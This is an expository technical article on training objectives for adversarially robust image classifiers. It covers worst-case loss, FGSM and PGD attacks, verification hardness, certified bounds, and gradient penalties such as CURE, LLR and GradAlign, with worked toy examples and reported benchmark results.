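# Loss functions for adversarial robustness: gradient penalties, margin losses and convex relaxation certificates

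## The worst-case loss and the need to approximate it

An image classifier that labels a photograph correctly can mislabel a copy whose pixels differ too little for a viewer to notice. A copy made for this purpose is an adversarial example, and a classifier is robust at an input if no change up to a given size makes it err. Most attempts to obtain robustness work through the loss function, the number that training minimises. The ordinary loss depends only on the network's output at the training example, while a robust loss depends on its output at every input an attacker could put in the example's place. A robust loss is easy to define, but no known method computes it fast enough to train a neural network of useful size, so researchers train on substitutes. Some penalise how steeply or erratically the loss changes around an input, and some reward distance between the input and the decision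 boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. Others use a computable upper bound on the loss any attacker can cause.

### The training objective

A classifier with K classes outputs K raw scores, the logits z_1, ..., z_K, and predicts the class with the highest one. For an input x whose true class is y, the score gap is

m(x) = z_y(x) − max over i ≠ y of z_i(x),

which is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. In terms of logits, as Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it, the cross-entropy is −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j). With two classes it reduces to log(1 + exp(−m)). With K classes it lies between that value and log(1 + (K −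 1) exp(−m)), so a large gap forces a small loss, and a negative gap forces a loss above log 2, about 0.693.

The attacker's changes must be limited, since otherwise the attacker could simply replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The perturbation region B(x) is the set of inputs the attacker may substitute for x. Usually it contains every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where the maximum norm ‖·‖∞ measures the largest change to any single coordinate. The attacker can then change every pixel value at once, each by up to ε. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common radius is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of a pixel value. This region only crudely approximates the set of images that look the same as x to a person, and finding better measures of similarity remains a research question.

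Given a region, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the goal of training as a min-max problem over the network's parameters θ:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in B(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ].

Here f_θ is the network, L is the classification loss, and the inner maximum is the worst-case loss at x. This loss is useful because it covers all attacks, including those not yet invented. If the worst-case cross-entropy at x is below log 2, every point in the region has a positive score gap, so no allowed change produces an error. However, because the maximum is inside the average, training has to solve a separate maximisation problem for each example, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*.

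### The linear case

For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner maximum has a closed form. Write the score gap as m(x) = w·x + b. The loss falls as the gap rises, so the attacker wants the lowest gap in the region. Moving coordinate i by δ_i changes the gap by w_i δ_i. With |δ_i| ≤ ε, the most damaging choice is δ_i = −ε sign(w_i), which costs ε|w_i|. The coordinates do not interact, so the costs add up:

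lowest gap in the region = m(x) − ε‖w‖₁,

where the l1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Setting the right-hand side to zero and solving for ε gives the radius at which the attacker first succeeds, m(x)/‖w‖₁. This is the input-space margin, the length of the smallest change that causes an error.

For w = (3, −1), b = 0, x = (1, 1) and ε = 0.1, the clean gap is 3 − 1 = 2. Since ‖w‖₁ = 4, the worst-case gap is 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.6. The attacker reaches it at (0.9, 1.1), where the gap is 2.7 − 1.1 = 1.6. The distance from x to the boundary is 2/4 = 0.5, and the gap is zero at (0.5, 1.5). The loss rises from 0.127 at x to 0.184 at the worst point.

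All the families of robust loss agree in this example. An attack that follows the gradient reaches the worst point in one step. A bound that takes the worst value of each term separately (3x₁ is at least 2.7, −x₂ at least −1.1) also gives a gap of 1.6. The gradient of the gap is w everywhere, so its l1 norm, 4, is exactly the rate at which the worst-case gap shrinks as ε grows. The distance to the decision boundary is m/‖w‖₁.

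The one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x_FGSM = x + ε sign(∇_x L(f_θ(x), y)).

FGSM finds the exact worst case for a logistic regression model because the model is linear. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a set of small greyscale digit images. Its error rate was 1.6% on the clean images and 99% on the FGSM images with ε = 0.25. The errors come from many small pixel changes that add up because they all push the model's output in the same direction, which can happen without any complicated curvature in the model.

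Training such a model against the worst case means minimising log(1 + exp(−(m − ε‖w‖₁))). This resembles l1 weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, but the penalty here reduces the gap inside the logarithm, whereas weight decay adds to the total loss. When an example's gap is already wide, the loss curve is flat and the penalty has almost no effect. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* cautions that such training only worsens existing underfitting. The result also depends on the norm. FGSM is the strongest attack on a linear model within a maximum-norm box, but according to *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018), a step along the raw gradient, scaled to unit Euclidean length, causes nearly the same error rate with less distortion.

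### One hidden layer separates the answers

Most neural networks put a nonlinear function between their linear layers, often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t). Two such units are enough to break the agreement. Call the following the example network. It has one input, two classes and the score gap

m(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x + 0.5) − 4 ReLU(−x − 0.5).

Let the input be x = 0 and let ε = 1, so the attacker can pick any point from −1 to 1. To the right of −0.5, only the first unit is active, and the gap falls at a rate of 1 as x increases. To the left of −0.5, only the second is active, and the gap falls at a rate of 4 as x decreases. The gap therefore peaks at 2.5 when x = −0.5, and its lowest value in the region is at one of the two ends.

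At x = 0 the gradient carries information about the first unit only. It points right, and FGSM goes to x = 1. The steeper slope on the left wins:

| Point | x | Score gap m | Loss log(1 + exp(−m)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 0 | 2.0 | 0.127 |
| FGSM | 1 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| True worst case | −1 | 0.5 | 0.474 |

Here FGSM underestimates the worst-case loss but correctly finds no error, since no point in the region has a negative gap. If the constant is 1.75 instead of 2.5, the clean gap is 1.25 and the gap at the FGSM point is 0.25, but the gap at x = −1 is −0.25, so FGSM misses an error inside the region.

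Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that FGSM is certain to find the worst point if the gradient is constant throughout the region, because it exactly maximises the linear approximation of the loss at x. The example network doesn't meet this condition, since the gradient of the gap jumps from −1 to 4 at x = −0.5.

### Why the exact maximum is out of reach

Splitting the example network at −0.5 gave an exact solution because the network is linear on each side, and a linear function on an interval has its extremes at the ends. The same method works for any ReLU network, since fixing whether each unit is on or off leaves a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n on/off patterns, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) observe in *Reluplex*. They verified properties of 45 networks from an early prototype of an aircraft collision-avoidance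 system. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and so up to 2^300, or about 10^90, patterns. Their solver, also called Reluplex, succeeded because most units in these searches never needed splitting, which isn't guaranteed in general.

An NP-completeness result suggests that no algorithm avoids the explosion for every network. A problem is NP-complete if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly and the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with that property. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The result applies to the problem of deciding whether any input satisfies a given set of linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. Robustness is a question of this type, since it asks whether some input in the region makes another logit at least as large as the true one. For a two-class network,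 we could answer it by computing the worst-case loss and checking whether it is at least log 2.

Katz and colleagues argue for the hardness by turning logic into weights. The source problem is 3-SAT, where one has a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and must decide whether some assignment of true and false makes all of them true. Give the network one input per variable, 1 for true and 0 for false. Negation is 1 − x. For a clause with values q₁, q₂ and q₃, one ReLU computes

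1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if at least one value is 1 and 0 if all are 0. The output adds up the clauses, so it reaches the number of clauses only when an assignment satisfies every one. Finding an input that produces this output means solving the formula.

A network's inputs are real numbers, however, so the construction must keep an attacker from using values like 0.4. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that the original safeguard let every value between 0 and 1 through. They replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof, which must show that a solution can be checked quickly. The original argument uses the input itself as the solution to check, but doesn't show that it can be written with a manageable number of digits.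 Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, which can be checked with a linear program. If the number of ReLUs is bounded, the problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from the number of nonlinear units. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

Approximating the answer is also hard in the worst case. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. They also show that listing the network's linear pieces is essentially optimal, under the common assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time. This method takes time on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) for ℓ layers of n units and d inputs, and d is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. For the smallest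 adversarial change in the l1 norm, a theorem in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve an approximation ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for a network with n neurons, unless P = NP. Using smooth activations such as the sigmoid does not seem to make the problem easier. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes that case as at least as hard, with its exact classification still open.

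*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that these constructions remain hard when a little noise disturbs their finely balanced weights. The proof encodes a 3-SAT formula in a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause. The network's maximum over the box [0, 1]^n is one third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment satisfies. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2^−11 is then added to every weight and bias. Soltanalian starts from formulas that are either fully satisfiable or far from it, so the gap between the maxima in the two cases grows in proportion to the number of clauses, and the noise flips the answer with probability at most exp(−c/8) for c clauses. Therefore, no exact verifier can run in expected polynomial time on every noisy network, given the standard assumption that randomised algorithms cannot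 solve all NP problems quickly. The theorem still starts from an adversarially chosen network, and Soltanalian states that typical trained networks may be easier to verify.

Training leaves less time for each inner maximisation than verification does. Thirty passes over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 require 1.5 million inner maximisations, and the network changes between batches. Even if an exact check took only one second per image, the checks alone would take more than 17 days. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, consider exact solvers too computationally demanding to build into training.

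### Bounds from below, bounds from above, and proxies

Evaluating the loss at any one point of the region gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Adversarial training uses the point that an attack finds, and the loss at that point is the adversarial loss. The standard attack for the purpose is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α:

x_(t+1) = Π[ x_t + α sign(∇_x L(f_θ(x_t), y)) ],

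where Π projects back into the region by clipping every coordinate to within ε of its original value. Each step costs a forward and a backward pass through the network. FGSM needs only one step, but training on it can end in catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness to multi-step attacks.

More steps alone do not help PGD find x = −1 on the example network. From x = 0, it moves to x = 1 and stays there. It reaches x = −1 only if it starts to the left of −0.5, and a uniformly random starting point has a 1/4 chance of falling there. The probability that ten independent random restarts all miss x = −1 is 0.75^10, or about 6%.

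Experiments on real networks were more encouraging than this toy example would suggest. Mądry and colleagues took five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10 and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each. The runs ended at many distant local maxima, but the loss values were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that attacks using only gradients will not find much better points than PGD does, but conceded that isolated, much higher maxima could exist where such a search does not reach. PGD therefore gives a good working estimate of the worst-case loss, but the estimate is still only a lower bound.

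A certificate bounds the worst-case loss from above. Wong and Kolter consider the set of all outputs that the attacker can produce by moving x within the region. For a network with several layers, this set is not convex, so it is hard to optimise over. They enclose it in a convex set, over which the search for the lowest gap becomes a linear program. The dual of this program gives a bound with a single backward pass. The convex set contains every output that a real input can produce and possibly some that no real input produces, so the bound may overestimate the worst-case loss but cannot underestimate it.

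De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, spell out how such a bound becomes a loss. Compute, for each wrong class i, a number that z_y − z_i never falls below anywhere in the region. Then evaluate the cross-entropy as if all these worst differences occurred at once. Cross-entropy does not change when one adds a constant to all logits, and it rises with the logit of any wrong class, so the result, the certified loss, is an upper bound:

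adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ certified loss.

Training to lower the adversarial loss may leave the worst-case loss high, because it can reduce the loss at the points the attack finds without reducing it elsewhere. Training to lower the certified loss reduces an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but if the bound is loose, training also uses some of the network's capacity to defend against outputs that no attacker can cause.

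Gradient penalties and distance losses are usually neither upper nor lower bounds on the worst-case loss. They replace the maximum with a quantity that tends to change with it: the size of the input gradient, its consistency across the region, or an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. The exact distance would determine whether the network is robust, since a distance greater than ε means robustness, but computing it is as hard as the original problem. The gradient at a single point can miss the worst case. In the example network, changing the coefficient 4 to 40 leaves the gap and its gradient at x = 0 the same but lowers the true worst gap from 0.5 to −17.5.

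### Clean, empirical and certified accuracy

Researchers report three kinds of test accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly without perturbation. Empirical accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a given attack. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved the classification correct throughout the perturbation region. The true robust accuracy lies between certified and empirical accuracy, and its exact value is usually unknown.

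An empirical robustness figure is too high when the attack used to measure it is weak. Croce and Hein trace many inflated figures to PGD with a fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all logits by a large constant changes no prediction, but it drives the probability of the true class so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero and PGD has no direction in which to step. This is a form of gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make a network seem robust. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient vanished in almost every coordinate, and dividing the logits by a constant let PGD measure robustness much more accurately.

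Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning for each defence. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one maximising the cross-entropy and the other a ratio of logit differences that does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the nearest misclassified point. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For all but two, they measured lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded 10%. They propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it finds every adversarial example.

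Certified accuracy can underestimate robust accuracy, by an amount that depends on the verifier. An incomplete verifier computes a relaxation in polynomial time, and when its lower bound on the gap is negative, the input may or may not be robust. A complete verifier splits the problem into cases, usually by branch and bound, until it finds a proof or a counterexample, which takes exponential time in the worst case. On the example network, it would return the counterexample x = −1 when the constant is 1.75 and prove the input robust when the constant is 2.5. An incomplete verifier whose lower bound is more than 0.5 too low would fail to certify the input in the second case.

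## Penalties on the size and curvature of input gradients

The simplest estimate of the worst-case loss treats the loss as linear near the input. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇L(x),

where the input gradient ∇L(x) lists how fast the loss rises with each coordinate of x. As with the linear classifier, the FGSM step makes the second term as large as possible. This gives

worst-case loss ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₁.

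The l1 norm appears because it is the dual of the maximum norm. The dual norm of a vector g is the largest value of δ · g over all δ of length at most 1, so it depends on how one measures the size of the attacker's changes. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the general rule that an attack of size ε in the lp norm raises the loss by about ε times the lq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. This estimate motivates adding a weighted gradient norm to the ordinary training loss.

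### Double backpropagation

Minimising this penalty requires the derivative of a derivative. Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the loss back through the layers to the weights, and one more step to the input gives ∇L(x). The norm of this gradient depends on the weights, so a second round of differentiation, through all the operations of the first, gives the weight changes that reduce it. Drucker and Le Cun introduced this procedure, double backpropagation, in the early 1990s because they expected networks that are less sensitive to input changes to generalise better.

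The extra differentiation takes less time than a multi-step attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, timed one batch on a large image classifier at 0.75 seconds for ordinary training, 1.85 seconds with a gradient penalty and 2.94 seconds for adversarial training with three PGD steps. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoid the second differentiation. They take a short step h along the normalised gradient d and replace the squared Euclidean norm of the gradient with ((L(x + hd) − L(x))/h)². Training this way on the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset took only 50% longer than ordinary training.

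Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested double backpropagation as a defence, penalising the squared Euclidean norm of the input gradient. On three sets of small images, two of digits and one of letters, their networks resisted FGSM examples made to fool other networks but seemed vulnerable to examples made from their own gradients. The second test matters more because an attacker may well have the network's weights.

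Simon-Gabriel and colleagues connected the penalty to adversarial training. To first order, the average of the clean loss and the loss at the FGSM point is L(x) + (ε/2)‖∇L(x)‖₁, so for small ε, training on this average amounts to penalising the l1 norm of the gradient. When they tested this on CIFAR-10 with small convolutional networks, gradient penalties, training on single-step attacks and PGD training gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. However, the test attacks changed pixels by only 0.5% of their range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255, and the linear approximation is less accurate for larger changes.

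The l1 norm of the gradient also grows with the number of input coordinates d, because standard initialisation gives gradient entries a typical size of 1/√d, and the absolute values of d such entries add up to about √d. In the same experiments, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels, which adds no information, and the networks trained on them were more vulnerable unless strongly regularised. During training, the gradient norm fell on the training images but rose on the test images, so a small penalty at the end of training may be a poor guide to the gradient norm on new inputs.

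### Small gradients without robustness

The argument that small gradients make a network robust has three premises:

1. The loss at x is low.
2. The input gradient at x is small.
3. The gradient changes little inside the perturbation region, so the linear estimate is close to the true loss.

The loss stays low at every point the attacker can reach if it is low at the input x, its gradient at x is small, and the gradient changes little between x and those points. Ordinary training lowers the loss at x, and the penalty shrinks the gradient there, but neither directly controls how the gradient changes away from x.

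On the example network, the gradient changes. The loss at x = 0 is 0.127 and its slope is 0.119, so for ε = 1 the first-order estimate is 0.127 + 0.119 = 0.246, while the true worst-case loss is 0.474. The estimate is also below the loss at the FGSM point, 0.313, because the cross-entropy curves upwards as the score gap shrinks.

Finlay and Oberman make the missing premise explicit in a bound on the input-space margin. Let ω be the largest amount by which the score gap anywhere in the region falls below its linear prediction. An input is robust if

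(m(x) − ω) / ‖∇m(x)‖₁ ≥ ε.

In the example network, m(x) is 2 and the slope of the gap has size 1. If ω were zero, the network would be safe up to a radius of 2. But at x = −1 the linear approximation predicts a gap of 3 and the actual gap is 0.5, so ω is 2.5 and the left-hand side is −0.5. The bound therefore does not certify this input, although the input is robust. Computing ω exactly also requires maximising over the region again. Finlay and Oberman estimate it by sampling and describe the resulting bounds as a heuristic measure of robustness.

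### Gradient masking

Scaling up the logits, which can stall PGD without changing any prediction, can also reduce a gradient penalty. In the example network with the constant 1.75, an attacker can cause a misclassification by moving the input from x = 0 to x = −1. Multiplying the score gap by 10 reduces the slope of the loss at x = 0 from 0.22 to 0.00004, but raises the loss at x = −1 from 0.83 to 2.58. The clean loss and the gradient penalty at x = 0 are then both almost zero, although the same attack still works. Scaling raises the loss on misclassified training examples, but this does not discourage it in a network that classifies every training example correctly.

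This effect, called gradient masking, also occurs in ordinary networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attacked a conventionally trained ImageNet classifier with ten steps of PGD, and it still classified 0.25% of the images correctly. The average gradient norm on those images was 0.03, compared with about 3,000 on the images where the attack succeeded. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy to zero, so the classifier was not robust on those images. Ross and Doshi-Velez saw the same effect in defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened output probabilities. The distilled network's gradients were so small that FGSM often left the image unchanged, but perturbations generated from other networks fooled it.

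Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the nine uncertified defences at ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that the defence itself causes. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a non-differentiable or numerically unstable step makes the gradient wrong or undefined, while random changes to the input or the network make it noisy. Defences that feed the output of one network evaluation into the next can behave like an extremely deep network, through which the gradient vanishes or explodes.

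Athalye and his co-authors developed an attack for each case. Against a randomised defence, for example, they differentiate the expected output over the random changes, which averages out the noise. Their results made researchers suspicious of any defence based on small gradients, and papers on gradient penalties now usually include attacks that use no gradients, perturbations transferred from another network and runs with many more steps. These checks can expose masking but cannot rule it out. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence may show none of the five warning signs on a popular list even though its apparent robustness comes from obfuscation.

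### Penalising the change in the gradient

If the gradient changes too much inside the region, a loss can penalise that change. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) observed in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss around the data. Curvature here means the eigenvalues of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. They then trained for low curvature directly to test whether it causes robustness or merely accompanies it.

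Their analysis replaces the loss near x with a quadratic. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise to cause an error, g the Euclidean norm of the gradient and ν the largest eigenvalue of H. The smallest successful change then has a Euclidean length of at least

(g/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

With c = g = 1, this is close to 1 when ν is close to 0 and 0.5 when ν = 4, even though the gradient at x is the same in both cases.

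Computing H for an image is too expensive, but its product with one direction z needs only two gradients, since Hz ≈ (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x))/h. The curvature regulariser, CURE, uses the FGSM direction, along which the loss tends to curve most:

L(x) + λ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖², with z = sign(∇L(x))/‖sign(∇L(x))‖₂.

The finite step h matters for ReLU networks because their logits are piecewise linear in the input. The logits' second derivatives are therefore zero almost everywhere, and a change in slope can be measured only over a finite step.

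Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used CURE to fine-tune two pretrained CIFAR-10 networks for 20 epochs with ε = 8/255. Under 20 steps of PGD, the smaller network reached 36.3% accuracy, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training, and the larger one reached 41.4%, compared with 45.8%. There was little sign of gradient masking, since the larger network's accuracy fell only to 41.1% under 100 PGD steps and was 44.5% under a gradient-free attack. CURE needs two backward passes for its penalty, whereas a strong attack needs around ten.

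CURE examines only one direction, however. On the example network that direction is to the right. With h = 1, the slope of the loss changes from 0.119 to 0.269, and the squared difference is 0.022 whether the coefficient on the left is 4 or 40. Local linearity regularisation (LLR), from Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, searches the whole region for the largest departure from the linear approximation:

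γ(ε, x) = max over δ of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇L(x)|.

By the triangle inequality, the loss at x + δ is at most L(x) + |δ · ∇L(x)| + γ. The LLR training loss penalises both extra terms,

L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ* · ∇L(x)|,

where δ* is the point at which the departure is largest. On the example network, that point is x = −1. The linear prediction there is 0.008, the actual loss is 0.474, and so γ is 0.466. The bound gives 0.127 + 0.119 + 0.466 = 0.712, which exceeds the true worst case of 0.474 and also log 2, so it would not prove this input robust. With the coefficient 40, γ rises to about 17.5, and the penalty registers the danger that CURE misses.

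In a real network, γ is a maximum that LLR can only approximate with gradient steps. The approximation may be too low, so LLR gives no certificate. But this search can be easier than a search for high loss. On the example network, small steps uphill on the departure reach x = −1 from any starting point left of 0, which is half the region, while PGD on the loss reaches it from only a quarter of the region.

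Real networks show a similar advantage. Qin and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with one or two PGD steps produced an extremely nonlinear loss surface and 0% accuracy under a strong attack. Training with two steps on γ alone gave 44.5%. They also retrained networks with several methods, including TRADES, which penalises the difference between predictions on clean and attacked inputs. These networks shared one architecture with a smooth activation and faced attacks of increasing strength. The strongest attack, Multi-Targeted, tries each wrong class in turn.

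| Method (CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255) | Clean | Weak 20-step attack | Multi-Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training has the highest accuracy under the weak attack but loses eight points under the strong one, which Qin and colleagues take as a possible sign that some obfuscation remains. LLR loses three points and is the most accurate under the strong attack. CURE also loses only three points but is the least accurate under both attacks. The originally published CURE network did worse, with 37.57% accuracy under the strongest attack. Qin and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in their retrained baselines to the learning-rate schedule, so part of the difference between published results comes from the training recipe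 rather than the loss.

On ImageNet with ε = 4/255, LLR reached 47.0% robust accuracy with two steps per update, while adversarial training reached 39.7% with thirty. LLR trained in 7 hours and adversarial training in 36, on the same number of chips. Qin and colleagues evaluated only the first 1,000 ImageNet test images and left out the Multi-Targeted attack because it required too much computation. At ε = 16/255, both methods reached about 6% robust accuracy, and LLR had much lower clean accuracy, 51.2% against 64.1%.

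### Gradient-norm training on ImageNet

These results suggested that a penalty on the gradient at clean inputs alone would not be enough. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to that simpler penalty and came close to adversarial training. They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, on

0.8 L(x) + 1.2 (ε/σ)‖∇L(x)‖₁,

where ε is 4/255 and σ = 0.225 converts it to the scale of the normalised pixels. The network started from pretrained weights and saw only unperturbed images. AutoAttack gave these results:

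| Training | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training, three PGD steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty reached about 92% of the robust accuracy with 63% of the computing time. A larger weight on the penalty raised the accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. Gradient masking does not seem to explain the result, because doubling the iterations of most of AutoAttack's component attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02%, and perturbations transferred from the adversarially trained network were weaker than those computed on the penalized network itself.

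The result depends heavily on the activation function. In a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, the penalty gave 6.82% robust accuracy with ReLU and 30.00% with GELU, a smooth alternative. Adversarial training gave 31.60% with ReLU and 32.64% with GELU. ReLU causes trouble in the second differentiation because the slope of a ReLU network at x depends on the biases only through which units are on. A small change to a bias usually leaves the slope unchanged, but the slope jumps when a unit switches on or off, and the gradient used for training does not reflect these jumps. Even with smooth activations, training collapsed without an adaptive optimiser and a small initial learning rate.

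Smoothness also makes a linear approximation more accurate near each image, which the penalty assumes but does not enforce. Although Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalised gradients only at clean images, the average error of a linear approximation between random points in the region was almost 200 times lower than after ordinary training. It was still about twice as high as after adversarial training. The two robust networks had similar gradient norms at clean images, but the gradient and curvature grew faster on the way to an adversarial example in the network trained with the penalty. This probably explains part of the remaining gap in robustness, which widens as ε grows. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.60% with the penalty and 42.05% with adversarial training. The adversarial training baseline was modest, with three PGD steps and 69.81% clean accuracy, compared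 with 77.74% for the penalty.

*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that adversarial training works best when the activation's largest second derivative is between 4 and 10, which suggests that an activation can be too smooth. GELU's largest second derivative is about 0.8, so the best activations in that study curve more sharply than the ones that made the gradient penalty effective. The experiments used adversarial training, so whether the same range suits gradient penalties is an open question.

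*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) derives the most sensitive input directions from the pattern of active units at the clean input, without using input gradients. In one experiment, seven directions out of 784 accounted for about two thirds of the effect of adversarial perturbations. Training with them takes as much compute as 2.8 PGD steps per epoch. The directions are no longer valid once a perturbation switches many units on or off, and multi-step adversarial training remains substantially better for large perturbations.

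## Penalties that align gradients within the perturbation region

CURE and LLR penalise changes in the gradient as a substitute for adversarial training. Penalising these changes can also fix the form of adversarial training that takes the least compute, which trains on FGSM examples and needs only one extra gradient per image. The FGSM point is the worst one only if the gradient at x is a reliable guide to the rest of the region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced gradient alignment, which measures this reliability, and GradAlign, a penalty that keeps alignment high while the network trains on FGSM examples.

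### When one step is enough

If the loss gradient is constant throughout the region, the linear approximation behind FGSM is exact, and so is the attack. The attack remains exact if the gradient varies in length but keeps its direction. The loss then rises along that direction and stays constant in every direction perpendicular to it, so the point furthest along it has the highest loss. In the linear classifier with w = (3, −1), for example, the loss gradient points along −w everywhere, but becomes 41% longer between x = (1, 1) and the worst point (0.9, 1.1) because the cross-entropy steepens as the score gap shrinks.

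Gradient alignment therefore compares directions only:

alignment = average over (x, y) and η of cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)),

where η is a uniformly random point of the box [−ε, ε]^d. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The GradAlign penalty is one minus the alignment, and training minimises

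L(x_FGSM) + λ(1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))),

averaged over the training images and the random η.

On the example network, the loss gradient points right when x is above −0.5 and left when x is below −0.5, so it reverses on a quarter of the interval from −1 to 1. In one dimension the cosine is always 1 or −1, so the alignment is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the GradAlign penalty is also 0.5.

The penalty does not depend on the size of the gradient. Raising the coefficient on the left-hand unit from 4 to 40 lets the attacker cause an error, but the penalty stays at 0.5. It is also 0.5 when the coefficient is 0.04, although the left side is then harmless and FGSM finds the true worst case at x = 1. A low penalty does not make a network robust either, since a linear classifier with very large weights has perfect alignment and is easy to attack. GradAlign is therefore used with FGSM training rather than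 in place of it. The penalty keeps the attack accurate, and training on the attacked images lowers the loss on them.

### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training often works well for many epochs and then fails abruptly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked one such run on the test images, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Until about epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the average loss under FGSM. Then accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, which means the gradient at an image became nearly perpendicular to the gradients around it.

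Wong, Rice and Kolter named this collapse catastrophic overfitting in 2020. Unlike ordinary overfitting, in which a network does well on its training data and badly on new data, it destroys robustness to multi-step attacks on the training images too. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes it as overfitting to the weak attack that generates the training examples, and reports that it also occurred in training with a different one-step attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion distinguish it from robust overfitting, a slow decline in test robustness during long adversarial training. GradAlign prevented the sudden collapse even in runs of 200 epochs, but the slow decline still occurred.

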